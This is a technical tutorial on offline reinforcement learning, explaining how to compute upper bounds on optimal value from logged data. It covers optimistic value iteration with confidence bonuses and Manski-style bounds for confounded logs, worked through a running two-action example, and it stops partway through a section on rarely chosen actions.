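# Upper bounds on optimal value from logged data, and their use in reward shaping and safe policy constraints

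## Optimal value and what a fixed log can say about it

Offline reinforcement learning studies how to make good decisions from a fixed log of past ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes the reward and adjusts, but an offline learner cannot collect new data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the usual reason for accepting this limit. In adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, people are part of the environment, and accurate simulators of people are hard to build. A program that experiments freely will make some of its worst decisions early, on real patients or students. An organisation that logs its normal operations gets data without changing anything it does.

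Most work in the field uses logged data to choose a policy. The same data can also support an upper bound on the value any policy could achieve.

### The decision process

Suppose a clinic treats a chronic illness over several visits. At each visit, a doctor notes the patient's condition, picks one of a few drugs, and later scores how well the patient did. The condition at the next visit depends partly on the drug and partly on chance. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). The patient's condition is the state, the drug is the action, the score is the reward, and a table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each next state after each state and action. The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, what happens next does not depend on earlier history. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that one can always make this assumption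 true by including the whole history in the state. However, this creates far more states, and each one appears less often in the log.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one run of the process. When a process has no fixed end, theorists multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. This keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. It also favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. When the horizon is finite and known, γ can be 1.

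The value of a policy in a state is the total reward that the policy collects from there to the end, on average. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach from state s. Q*(s, a) is the highest value that any policy can reach after taking action a first. The two are linked by the Bellman optimality equations, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, write for a process with H steps:

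$$Q_h^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_h(s,a) + V_{h+1}^*(s')\big], \qquad V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a), \qquad V_{H+1}^* = 0$$

Here h counts the steps and s′ is the next state. No rewards remain after the last step, so the value there is 0. At the last step, the optimal value is the highest expected reward of any action. At each earlier step, each action is worth its expected reward plus the expected optimal value of the next state, and the optimal value is the highest of these. This one-step update is the Bellman optimality operator. Applying it backwards from the last step gives V* exactly if the true rewards and transition probabilities are known, but a log contains only samples of them.

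### The log and its coverage

Each entry in a log holds a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The behaviour policy is the rule used to choose the logged actions, and the learner often does not know it. Jin and colleagues allow the actions to come from a rule that changed over time, or even from an adversary, as long as each reward and next state follow the true probabilities for the recorded state and action. An unobserved confounder, a factor missing from the log that influenced both the action and its result, can break that condition.

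What matters more is where the behaviour policy went. Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that some policy of interest would visit. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure it with a ratio. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the policy spends on a state-action pair, and μ(s, a) the share of the log that the pair makes up. The coverage coefficient is the smallest C for which

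$$\frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the log, its C is at least 10. If the pair never occurs in the log, C is infinite.

Theorists distinguish single-policy coverage, where C is finite for one policy (usually the optimal one), from all-policy coverage, where one finite C works for every policy. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) uses the game of Go to illustrate how demanding all-policy coverage is. Almost every position and move is reachable under some policy, so even a log spread evenly over all of them would have to be enormous.

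### A two-step example

A small example illustrates most of what follows. The same situation occurs at each of two steps, with two available actions, a and b, and rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, the log contains 80 choices of a, with a mean reward of 0.5, and 20 choices of b, with a mean reward of 0.9. Because the first action doesn't affect the situation at the second step, V* at the start is the larger of the two actions' true mean rewards at the first step plus the larger of the two at the second.

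The trivial upper bound on V* requires no data. It is the largest possible reward per step times the number of steps left. When no reward exceeds 1 and two steps remain, for example, no policy can average more than 2 in total. With discounting and no fixed end, the bound is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. It holds even if the log is confounded, has poor coverage or is empty, because it depends only on the range of the rewards. A bound computed from data is therefore useful only if it is lower. The trivial bound is so easy to compute that algorithms use it routinely. Jin and colleagues cap every value estimate at H − h + 1, which is the number of steps left when rewards are at most 1.

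A naive estimate from the data takes the action that looks better at each step and adds the two values, giving 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. It is a sensible guess at V*, but it is neither a bound on V* nor the value of a particular policy.

The value of one given policy is the easiest of these to estimate from a log, at least when the log covers that policy. The behaviour policy in the example earns about 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 per step, or 1.16 over both steps. For a different policy, such as always taking b, a classic method is importance sampling, which weights each logged run by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it. If the decision-maker picked b with probability 0.2 at each step, independently, then about 4% of runs contain b twice. Each of those gets a weight of 25, and every other run gets a weight of 0. With ten steps, a run that contains b at every step would get a weight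 of 5^10, or nearly ten million. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon, and they illustrate it with a similar process, with a single state and two actions, where a moderate log should be enough. It is enough if the method uses the fact that the same state recurs. Averaging b's rewards at each step and adding the averages gives a value of about 1.8 for always taking b.

The optimal value, V*, is the maximum value over all policies, including those that nobody has tried or written down, and the learner does not know which policy attains it. In the example, the naive estimate of V* equals the estimated value of "always b" because b looks better at both steps. If b were really the worse action, the true values would differ, because V* would be the value of some other policy.

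A bound on the optimal value V* is a number, computed from the log and some stated assumptions, that is guaranteed to be no lower than V* (an upper bound) or no higher (a lower bound). Lower bounds are relatively easy to get. V* is at least as high as the value of any policy, so a lower bound on any single policy's value is also a lower bound on V*. An upper bound is harder because it has to hold for every policy at once. For example, a proof that "always a" averages at most 1.2 would still allow V* to be as high as 2.

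By that standard 1.8 fails, because it depends on the mean of 20 observations at each step, and so small a sample can easily give a misleading mean. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, so that b succeeded 18 times out of 20 at each step. This log is compatible with a V* of either 1.9 or 1.6. If b's true success rate were 0.95 at both steps, V* would be 1.9, and 20 tries at one step would still produce 18 successes or fewer about 26 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 0.8, with a still the worse action, V* would be 1.6, and 20 tries at one step would produce 18 successes or more about 21 per cent of the time.

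The naive estimate can fall below V* on the one log the learner has, even though its average over many possible logs is at least V*. The average is this high because taking the larger of two noisy means tends to select one that came out too high.

### Why offline learners prefer lower bounds

The same upward bias is harmful when the aim is to choose a policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a one-step problem in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Nearly all of the log consists of the best action. If another action appears once and happens to give 1, its sample mean is 1, twice that of the best action, and a learner that picks the highest sample mean will choose it. They prove that more data of the same kind does not fix this. For any log size of 500 or more, there is a problem in which the best action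 makes up at least 90 per cent of the data on average, and picking the highest sample mean still loses a constant amount of expected reward. Jin and colleagues call this mechanism spurious correlation, where an action can have the highest sample mean largely because it rarely appears in the log.

The standard remedy is pessimism. The learner subtracts from each sample mean a penalty that shrinks as the number of observations grows, and then picks the action with the highest result, which is a lower confidence bound on the true mean. For one step with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty

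$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where A is the number of actions, N(a) is how often action a occurs in the log, and δ is the accepted probability of error. Put in the running example with δ at 0.05. The penalty is 0.17 for a and 0.33 for b, the lower bounds are 0.33 and 0.57, and the learner still picks b. Had the log contained b only five times, with the same mean of 0.9, its penalty would be 0.66 and its lower bound 0.24. The learner would then stick with a.

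This looks like mere timidity, but there is a short argument that it is the right kind of timidity. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) sets it out in three terms. Let V(π) be the value of policy π, L(π) a lower bound on it, π* the optimal policy, and π̂ the policy with the highest lower bound. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*)\big] + \big[L(\pi^*) - L(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[L(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

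The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest lower bound, and the last is at most zero because L is a lower bound. So the loss is at most V(π*) − L(π*), the slack in the bound at the optimal policy. This guarantee doesn't depend on how loose the bound is for other policies, which is why pessimistic methods can often work with only single-policy coverage.

If the learner instead picks the policy π̂ that maximises an upper bound U, its loss is at most U(π̂) − V(π̂), the slack in the bound at that policy. A high upper bound is often high because the log contains little evidence to lower it. This is tolerable and even useful for a learner that can still act, because trying the policy yields data that shrinks the slack. An offline learner cannot collect that data, so the error goes uncorrected. Jin and colleagues observe that their penalty is the exploration bonus of online learning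 with its sign flipped.

Pessimism has costs of its own. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, complain that existing methods fix the degree of conservatism during training, through a setting that is hard to interpret, and that a poor choice can make them fail. Nor is pessimism always the best use of a log. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in one-step problems where the behaviour policy takes the best action more than half the time, simply copying the most frequent action gives an error that shrinks exponentially with the size of the log. The guarantee for the lower-bound method shrinks only with the square root. (In the running example, copying would mean choosing a, which is probably a mistake.)

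### What an upper bound is for

An upper bound, then, is a poor basis for deciding what to deploy. Its strength is in ruling things out.

An upper bound on optimal value can help a learner that has a log now and can experiment later. Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, compute upper and lower bounds on the optimal value from a fixed log and give both to an online learner. The learner starts with optimistic value estimates for everything it has not tried, and the upper bound caps these estimates, so it spends less time on options that could never have yielded high reward. Hong and colleagues likewise suggest that upper bounds can help when a learner fine-tunes on new data. An upper bound can also enter the reward as a potential function. To obtain a useful upper bound, Reboul and Halconruy assume that the behaviour policy reaches every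 state with some minimum probability, a much stronger condition than single-policy coverage.

A second use is to forbid actions. Suppose an upper bound shows that no policy starting with action a can average more than 1.3, while some known policy is guaranteed to average at least 1.4. Then a cannot be an optimal first move, and the learner can drop it without trying it again. An action whose best possible outcome is unacceptable in absolute terms can be forbidden without this comparison.

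The same mathematics can be used to limit harm. If the reward measures damage instead of benefit, the optimal value is the largest expected damage any policy could cause. An upper bound on that value applies to every policy, including ones nobody has designed yet.

All of these uses require a valid bound. If b's true mean is 0.95 and a designer treats 1.8 as the upper bound, a learner may discard a policy worth 1.9, and a limit on damage computed the same way would be too low. The trivial bound of 2 avoids that error but doesn't rule anything out.

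## Optimistic value iteration: from error bars on each step to a bound on optimal value

An upper bound on V* has to hold for every policy, and there are too many policies to check one at a time. The Bellman equations reduce the task to comparisons between one step and the next, and error bars on logged averages are enough to make those comparisons safely.

### The Bellman inequality

Take any table of numbers U_h(s), one for each step and state, with U_{H+1} = 0 after the last step. Suppose that for every step, state and action

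$$U_h(s) \ge r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,U_{h+1}(s')$$

where r is the expected reward and P gives the true transition probabilities. For the best action, the right-hand side is the Bellman optimality update of U. The condition therefore means that U is at least its own update in every state. Any such U is at least V* in every state.

The proof works backwards from the end, where U and V* are both 0 after the last step. Suppose that U is at least V* in every state at step h + 1. Replacing U with V* on the right-hand side can't increase it, because probabilities are never negative, and the result is Q*_h(s, a). So U_h(s) is at least Q*_h(s, a) for every action, including the best one, and is therefore at least V*_h(s). Repeating the argument extends the bound back to step 1.

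The proof relies only on monotonicity, meaning that raising the values at the next step never lowers the update, so it doesn't have to enumerate policies. The trivial bound meets the condition for any transition probabilities, because H − h + 1 is the largest single reward, 1, plus the trivial bound at the next step, H − h.

V* also meets the condition, with equality at the best action, so it is the smallest table that does. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) builds on a classic linear program that makes this explicit. The program minimises the value at the starting state, subject to the inequality above for every state, action and step. The minimum is the optimal value at that state, and every table that meets the constraints is an upper bound on V*.

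The converse is false, because a valid upper bound can violate the inequality. For example, suppose U equals V* at the first step but is far above it at the second. U is still an upper bound everywhere, but it violates the inequality at the first step.

### Processes with no fixed end

With discounting and no last step, backward induction has no starting point. Let T be the Bellman optimality operator, and suppose that U ≥ TU in every state. T is monotone, so applying it to both sides gives TU ≥ T²U, and repeating this shows that the sequence U, TU, T²U, … never increases. T is also a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two value functions to at most γ times its size. The sequence therefore converges to V*, the only function that T leaves unchanged. Since the sequence starts at U and never increases, U ≥ V*. *CertRL* (2020) contains a computer-checked proof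 that V* is this fixed point and that repeated updates converge to it.

Each further update yields another valid bound, no higher than the last, but progress can be slow. When γ is 0.99, it takes 69 updates to guarantee that the largest gap has at least halved.

Without discounting, the equation may have several solutions. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, study such problems, for instance finding the highest probability of ever reaching a goal, where the true answer is the smallest solution. If an update doesn't raise a candidate's value at any state, the candidate is still an upper bound on the true answer. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) calls this rule Park induction. But repeated updates may stop at a larger solution. In one of Hartmanns and Kaminski's examples, the true probability at the starting state is 0.5, but a loop between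 two other states allows larger solutions too.

Their algorithm has the same name as the method in this section but solves a different problem. It assumes a fully known model, computes values from below, sets a candidate upper bound slightly higher, and checks the candidate with the inequality. In the same example, after four rounds the lower value at the starting state was 0.42 and the candidate was 0.47. One update raised the candidate to 0.476, so the algorithm rejected it. After nine rounds the lower value was 0.474 and the new candidate was 0.524. An update lowered that candidate to 0.519 and raised no other state's value, which proved that the candidate was an upper bound.

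### Error bars in place of the true model

An offline learner does not know P, so it cannot run that check directly. It can count. Let N be the number of times the log contains action a in state s at step h. The estimated probability P̂ of a next state is the share of those N cases that led there. The learner then adds a bonus b, large enough to cover the amount by which the estimate may be too low:

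$$\sum_{s'} \big(P_h(s'\mid s,a) - \hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,U_{h+1}(s') \le b_h(s,a)$$

Starting from U_{H+1} = 0 and working backwards, optimistic value iteration computes

$$U_h(s) = \max_a \min\Big\{H-h+1,\; r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,U_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a)\Big\}$$

If all the bonuses are large enough to make up any shortfall, each entry before the cap is at least the true update. This still holds after the cap, because the true update can't exceed H − h + 1 when the next values are at most H − h. So U passes the Bellman test and is an upper bound on V*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls this lemma "Bonuses ensure optimism". If the mean rewards are also unknown, the learner replaces r with an upper confidence limit.

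The bonus at each step only has to cover the sampling error at that step, because U_{h+1} already includes the bonuses for later steps. Hong and colleagues separate the same two sources of error in their lower bounds.

The simplest bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of N independent observations is likely to fall from its true mean. For a fixed function with values between 0 and H − h, and an accepted failure probability of δ′, it gives

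$$b = (H-h)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

This formula uses only the range of possible values. A Bernstein bonus also uses their variance, so it can be much smaller when the likely next states are worth about the same. The version in Reboul and Halconruy, with L for the logarithmic term, is

$$b = 2\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\,L}{N}} + \frac{14\,(H-h)\,L}{3N}$$

Suppose that ten steps remain after the current one, the variance of the next value is 1, and the logarithmic term is 10 in both formulas. With 100 observations, the Hoeffding bonus is 2.2 and the Bernstein bonus is 5.3. With 10,000, they are 0.22 and 0.11. The Bernstein bonus is smaller only once there are enough data to make its last term small.

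Both formulas assume a function chosen independently of the sample, but the learner computes U_{h+1} from the same log. When a patient moves from one visit to the next, the new condition counts towards P̂ for the earlier visit and is also the starting state of the later visit, whose outcome helps to determine U_{h+1}. Computing U_{h+1} from separate data removes this dependence.

Another solution is to aim the bonus at V* itself. The learner doesn't know V*, but V* does not depend on the log. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) uses this in its induction. If U ≥ V* at the next step, then

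$$r + \hat P U + b \;\ge\; r + \hat P V^* + b \;\ge\; r + P V^* = Q^*$$

as long as b covers the sampling error for V* alone. The result is a valid bound that may fail the Bellman test. A Hoeffding bonus fits this argument at once, since it needs only the range of V*. A Bernstein bonus needs the variance of V*, which the learner has to replace with something computable. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) handles this with an update whose total, bonus included, never falls when the next values rise. The learner can then safely insert its own optimistic values.

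### The two-step example with error bars

In the running example, the situation at the second step is always the same, so only the rewards need error bars. With 100 decisions at each step, 80 for a and 20 for b, the one-sided 95% Hoeffding error bar, √(ln 20 / 2N), is 0.137 for a and 0.274 for b. Adding these to the sample means of 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.637 for a and 1.174 for b, and the cap reduces b's upper limit to 1.

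With 10,000 decisions at each step in the same proportions, the error bars are a tenth as wide. The upper limits are then 0.514 for a and 0.927 for b. Working backwards gives these totals:

| Decisions at each step | Limit for a | Limit for b | Bound on Q* for a first | Bound on Q* for b first | Bound on V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.637 | 1 | 1.64 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.514 | 0.927 | 1.44 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

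The smaller log doesn't lower the bound on V*, because 20 observations of b are too few to rule out a perfect success rate. It does bound the reward a learner can get after starting with a. The larger log lowers the bound on V* to 1.85, slightly above the naive estimate of 1.8.

But 1.85 does not come with 95% confidence. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, and the table has four, one for each action at each step. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, here 20%, whether or not the failures are independent. For all four limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the learner sets each one's failure probability to 1.25%. This raises the limit for b to 0.933 and the bound on V* to 1.87.

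A bound on V* alone requires only that the limit for the best action at each step hold. If the limit for a worse action is too low, the maximum is still at least the limit for the best one. The best action is fixed, even though the learner does not know which it is, so the union bound covers two events instead of four and the bound on V* is 1.86. The induction in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* also follows only the optimal action. To rule out particular actions, a learner needs valid limits for all of them.

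In larger problems, the union bound covers every state, action and step. The error bars widen slowly as the number of combinations grows, because that number enters through a logarithm. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, there are 500,000 limits, and requiring all of them to hold together with 95% confidence widens each Hoeffding error bar by a factor of only 2.3. A much bigger problem is that the logged data are spread thinly over those 500,000 combinations.

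These calculations also treat the number of observations as fixed. If a doctor stops using a drug after a run of bad results, the count depends on the outcomes. One safe correction is to extend the union bound to every count that could have occurred, which again increases the logarithmic term.

### The most favourable model

The learner can also get this kind of bound by considering every model, meaning every set of transition probabilities, that is reasonably compatible with the log. It then looks for the highest value that any policy achieves in any of these models. If the true model is among them, this value is at least V*.

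An interval decision process, which gives each transition probability a range instead of a single number, is a convenient collection of this kind. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from logged counts. They assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible, divide the accepted error among them, and use a two-sided Hoeffding half-width of √(ln(2/δ′)/2N) for each. They need the least favourable model in the collection because their aim is safety, but the same intervals can also be used to compute an upper bound.

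The most favourable probabilities for one state and action are easy to find. Suppose that three next states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that every half-width is 0.1, which takes about 265 observations when δ′ is 0.01. Each probability starts at its lower limit: 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. This leaves 0.3 to distribute. Adding 0.2 to the best state's probability brings it to its upper limit, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the middle state. The probabilities are then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which give an expected next value of 0.55, compared with 0.45 under the estimates. Repeating this for every action at every step, from the last step backwards, gives the bound.

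The difference of 0.10 is, in effect, a bonus. Neu and Pike-Burke prove that this is no accident. Let C be the set of plausible next-state probabilities for one state and action. The value of the most favourable model is exactly what value iteration gives with the bonus

$$b_h(s,a) = \max_{p \in C_h(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \big(p(s') - \hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,U_{h+1}(s')$$

Searching over models and policies together is not a convex problem when written directly, because the unknown transition probabilities multiply the unknown frequencies with which a policy visits each state. Neu and Pike-Burke make it convex by replacing each product with a single variable, the probability of being in a state, taking an action and moving to a given next state. The dual of this convex problem is the backward recursion with bonuses. Their result applies to convex sets of transition probabilities that restrict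 each state and action separately, by limiting a suitable distance from the estimate. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this equivalence to treat a wide range of optimistic algorithms together.

In the model view, the exact bonus needs no cap, because every model in the collection is a proper decision process with rewards of at most 1 and so has a value of at most H − h + 1. In practice, algorithms often use a simpler formula that is at least as large as the exact bonus and can exceed this limit, which is when the cap matters. Suppose that the estimate puts probability 0.95 on a state worth 1 and 0.05 on a state worth 0, and that the set allows up to 0.1 of probability to shift. The most favourable model can shift only the 0.05 on the state worth 0, which gives a value of 1, whereas a formula that always adds the full 0.1 gives 1.05.

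A confidence set covers every possible value function at once, so the dependence between U_{h+1} and the data no longer matters. However, the resulting error bars can be wider. In Neu and Pike-Burke's comparison, the width for a set that limits the total difference between two distributions over S next states scales as √(S/N), while an error bar for one fixed function scales as √(1/N). With 100 possible next states, the first is ten times wider, before constants. Neu and Pike-Burke acknowledge that their guarantees for such methods are worse by a factor of √S than the best ones for methods that design the bonus directly.

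### How Reboul and Halconruy compute both bounds

Reboul and Halconruy use the bonus version for the offline phase of what they call envelope shaping. The output covers every state and every state-action pair. They assume that rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and that the log contains K independent runs of one behaviour policy. The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Split the K runs at random into H groups of nearly equal size, one for each step.
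2. For step h, count state-action pairs and next states using only group h.
3. Set both bounds to 0 after the last step.
4. From step H back to step 1, compute a Bernstein bonus for each state and action. The variance in it is the larger of the variances of the upper and lower bounds at the next step.
5. For the upper bound on Q*, add the reward, the estimated average of the next upper bound, and the bonus. For the lower bound, average the next lower bound instead and subtract the bonus.
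6. In each state, take the highest upper bound over actions as the upper bound on V*, and the highest lower bound as the lower bound on V*.

The split makes group h independent of the bounds at step h + 1, which depend only on the groups for later steps. The union bound covers 2SAH events, one for each combination of bound, state, action and step, which gives the logarithmic term L = ln(8SAH/δ). When a state-action pair occurs at most once in its group, the bonus takes its largest value, H − h. If all the bonuses are large enough, then V* lies between the two bounds at every state and step, by the backward induction earlier in this section.

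The proof assumes that the upper bound at step h + 1 lies between 0 and H − h, but the printed algorithm omits the line that would cap it. For example, at the second-to-last step, a reward of 1, a next value of 1 and a bonus of 1 add up to 3, although only two steps remain. Capping the step-h upper bound at H − h + 1, and raising any negative lower bound to 0, fixes the proof without weakening the bounds.

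Splitting the log leaves few observations for each step. One of Reboul and Halconruy's experiments has ten steps, 20 states per step, three actions and 6,000 logged runs. Each step gets 600 runs for its 60 state-action pairs, or about ten observations per pair if the log is evenly spread. With δ at 0.05, L is 13.8, and the bonus stays at its maximum until a pair has more than 64 observations, so with this much data the formula in the proof would barely improve on the trivial bound. Using all 6,000 runs at every step would give about 100 observations per pair, but the independence argument would no longer apply. They note that newer procedures use the data more efficiently.

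None of this reasoning about validity requires the behaviour policy to reach every state. A pair with no data gets the maximum bonus, and the bound remains true, if useless. Coverage matters for the width. The gap between the bounds at one step is at most twice the bonus plus the average gap at the next step, and adding this up over all the steps gives

$$\overline V_1(s) - \underline V_1(s) \le 2H^2\left[2\sqrt{\frac{2HL}{K d_{\min}}} + \frac{14}{3}\cdot\frac{2HL}{K d_{\min}}\right]$$

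where d_min is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits a pair. Reboul and Halconruy's coverage assumption sets a minimum probability for states only, which isn't quite enough. If the behaviour policy reaches a state but never takes action b there, the upper bound for b stays at its trivial value, and so does the maximum over actions. Their proof takes d_min over the pairs that the behaviour policy does visit, then applies it to the action with the highest upper bound, which may be one that the policy never takes. The result needs a minimum probability for every action in every state.

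They ask for such broad coverage because single-policy coverage would guarantee tight bounds only along the optimal policy. The upper bounds for poor actions missing from the log would stay near H, so a learner could not discard those actions. The behaviour policy does not have to be good and can choose actions at random.

Even with full coverage, the guaranteed width falls slowly. With ten steps, a d_min of 1% and L at 14, it drops below the trivial width of 10 at about 50 million runs and reaches 1 at about 4.5 billion. Real gaps can be far smaller, because the formula treats every pair as the rarest one, with the largest possible variance.

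## Bounds when the log omits what the decision-maker knew

Error bars account for chance but not for an unobserved confounder. If the decision-maker knew something that the log omits, more data may only narrow the error bars around a wrong estimate.

*On Under-exploration in Bandits with Mean Bounds from Confounded Data* (Sharma, Basu and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. The drug tPA is highly effective for acute ischaemic stroke if given within three hours of the first symptoms. After that, the risk of bleeding is higher, and guidelines recommend a less effective therapy instead. Suppose a hospital logs the treatment and the outcome but not the time since the symptoms began. tPA will look better than the alternative because doctors gave it mainly to the patients it suited. A remote clinic where most patients arrive late could harm them if it relied on that log to choose treatments.

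### The confounded decision process

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) models this situation as a confounded Markov decision process. At each step, a hidden factor u is drawn at random. The logged decision-maker chooses an action based on both the state s and u. The reward and the next state depend on s, u and the action. The log records everything except u, and the learner must later act on the state alone.

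Averaging over u gives an expected reward r(s, a) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which describe what happens when someone takes action a in state s without knowing u. The Bellman equations therefore still hold, and V* is the highest value that any policy can reach if it sees only the state.

The logged decision-maker saw more than the log records, and so may do better than V*. The average total reward in the log is therefore no longer a safe lower bound on V*, even with unlimited data.

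The model also requires u to be drawn anew at each step. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) call such confounders memoryless in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*. An accident during treatment is memoryless, but an unrecorded genetic condition is not, because it stays the same from visit to visit. If the hidden factor persists, the patients who reach a given state under one policy can differ from those who reach it under another. Kausik and colleagues prove that a standard method for estimating a policy's value can then be wrong by an amount proportional to the horizon, even if the data is unlimited and the decision-maker ignored the hidden factor. The bounds below assume memoryless confounders.

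### Why more data does not help

In the running example, the doctor chose action a 80% of the time, with a mean reward of 0.5, and action b 20% of the time, with a mean reward of 0.9. We can't tell from the log how b would have worked for the patients who got a, because none of them received b.

Perhaps b would have worked for all of them. Its true mean would then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.98. Or perhaps the doctor could recognise the few patients who respond to b, and it would have failed for everyone else. Its true mean would then be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Both possibilities produce the same log, however many entries it has, so the effect of b is not identifiable.

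The problem grows with the number of steps. Kausik and colleagues construct two confounded processes, each with its own behaviour policy, whose logs have exactly the same distribution. The value of a third policy differs between the two processes by 2εH, where H is the number of steps and ε increases with the hidden factor's influence on the logged choices. With ten steps and ε = 1/2 − 1/H², the difference is 9.8, and the maximum possible value is 10. This happens even though the hidden factor affects rewards only through the transitions.

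### Manski's bound

The log does still limit how good an action can be. The standard argument comes from the economist Charles Manski. Let β(a | s) be the share of visits to state s in which the decision-maker chose a, and let r̃(s, a) be the mean logged reward on those visits. The true mean of a is an average over two groups of visits:

$$r(s,a) = \beta(a\mid s)\,\tilde r(s,a) + \big(1-\beta(a\mid s)\big)\,r_{\text{unseen}}(s,a)$$

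The last term is the mean reward that a would have earned on the visits where the decision-maker chose something else. The log contains no information about it, but it can't exceed the largest possible reward, r_max. Therefore

$$r(s,a) \le \beta(a\mid s)\,\tilde r(s,a) + \big(1-\beta(a\mid s)\big)\,r_{\max}$$

This gives upper bounds of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60 for a and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.98 for b. Using the smallest possible reward, 0, for the unseen part gives lower bounds of 0.40 and 0.18. The two ranges overlap, so the log doesn't show which drug is the better choice for someone who can't see what the doctor saw.

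The argument needs no assumption about how the doctor chose. It holds whether the doctor was brilliant, careless or tossing a coin. (If the doctor really did toss a coin, the ordinary error bars are valid and usually far tighter, so this bound is worth using only when nobody can rule out confounding.)

The figures 0.60 and 0.98 treat the shares and means as known exactly, but bounds estimated from a finite log need error bars. Manski's bound for a is the average, over all decisions, of a score that equals the observed reward if the doctor chose a and 1 otherwise. Because every decision counts towards the average, the one-sided 95% Hoeffding error bar is the same for both drugs. With 100 decisions it is 0.12, which gives limits of 0.72 for a and, after capping, 1 for b. With 10,000 decisions, the limits are 0.612 and 0.992. Li and colleagues use the log's averages without error bars, so strictly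 their guarantee applies only to an unlimited log.

### The causal Bellman optimality equation

The same split works for transitions. P̃(s′ | s, a) is the share of logged visits to s that led to s′ when the decision-maker chose a. On the other visits, a could have led anywhere, and in the most favourable case it would always have led to the best next state.

This is the same search for the most favourable model as in the previous section, but with a different source of uncertainty. Each next state s′ gets at least the probability that the log guarantees, β(a | s) P̃(s′ | s, a), and the best state gets all of the remaining probability, 1 − β(a | s).

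Li and colleagues put both parts into the Bellman equation and call the result the causal Bellman optimality equation:

$$\overline V_h(s) = \max_a\Big[\beta_h(a\mid s)\Big(\tilde r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\tilde P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\overline V_{h+1}(s')\Big) + \big(1-\beta_h(a\mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\max} + \max_{s'}\overline V_{h+1}(s')\Big)\Big]$$

with the bound set to 0 after the last step. The first large bracket is the usual Bellman update, computed from the visits on which the decision-maker chose a. The second is the best conceivable outcome on all other visits, which is the largest reward followed by a move to the state with the highest bound. The shares β and 1 − β weight the two, and the outer maximum picks the action with the highest total.

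They prove that this recursion never falls below V*, using the same backward induction as for the Bellman inequality to carry the bound from step h + 1 back to step h. Q*(s, a) is the sum of one part from the visits where the decision-maker chose a and another from the remaining visits. Replacing V* with its upper bound cannot lower the first part. The second part is at most 1 − β, the share of remaining visits, multiplied by the sum of r_max and the best next value. The sum of these two bounds is therefore at least Q*(s, a) for each action, and its maximum over actions is at least V*(s).

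In practice, Li and colleagues also cap the best next value at (H − h) r_max. The cap has no effect if the recursion starts from 0 after the last step, because each step adds at most r_max.

In the running example, the bound at the second step is the larger of 0.60 and 0.98. At the first step, the equation gives

- for a: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.98) + 0.2 × (1 + 0.98) = 1.58
- for b: 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.98) + 0.8 × (1 + 0.98) = 1.96

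With confounding, the bound on V* is therefore 1.96 even with an unlimited log, just below the trivial bound of 2. Without confounding, 10,000 decisions at each step lowered the bound to about 1.86.

### Why the rarely chosen action dominates

With rewards between 0 and 1, Manski's bound for one step is

$$1 - \beta(a\mid s)\,\big(1-\tilde r(s,a)\big)$$

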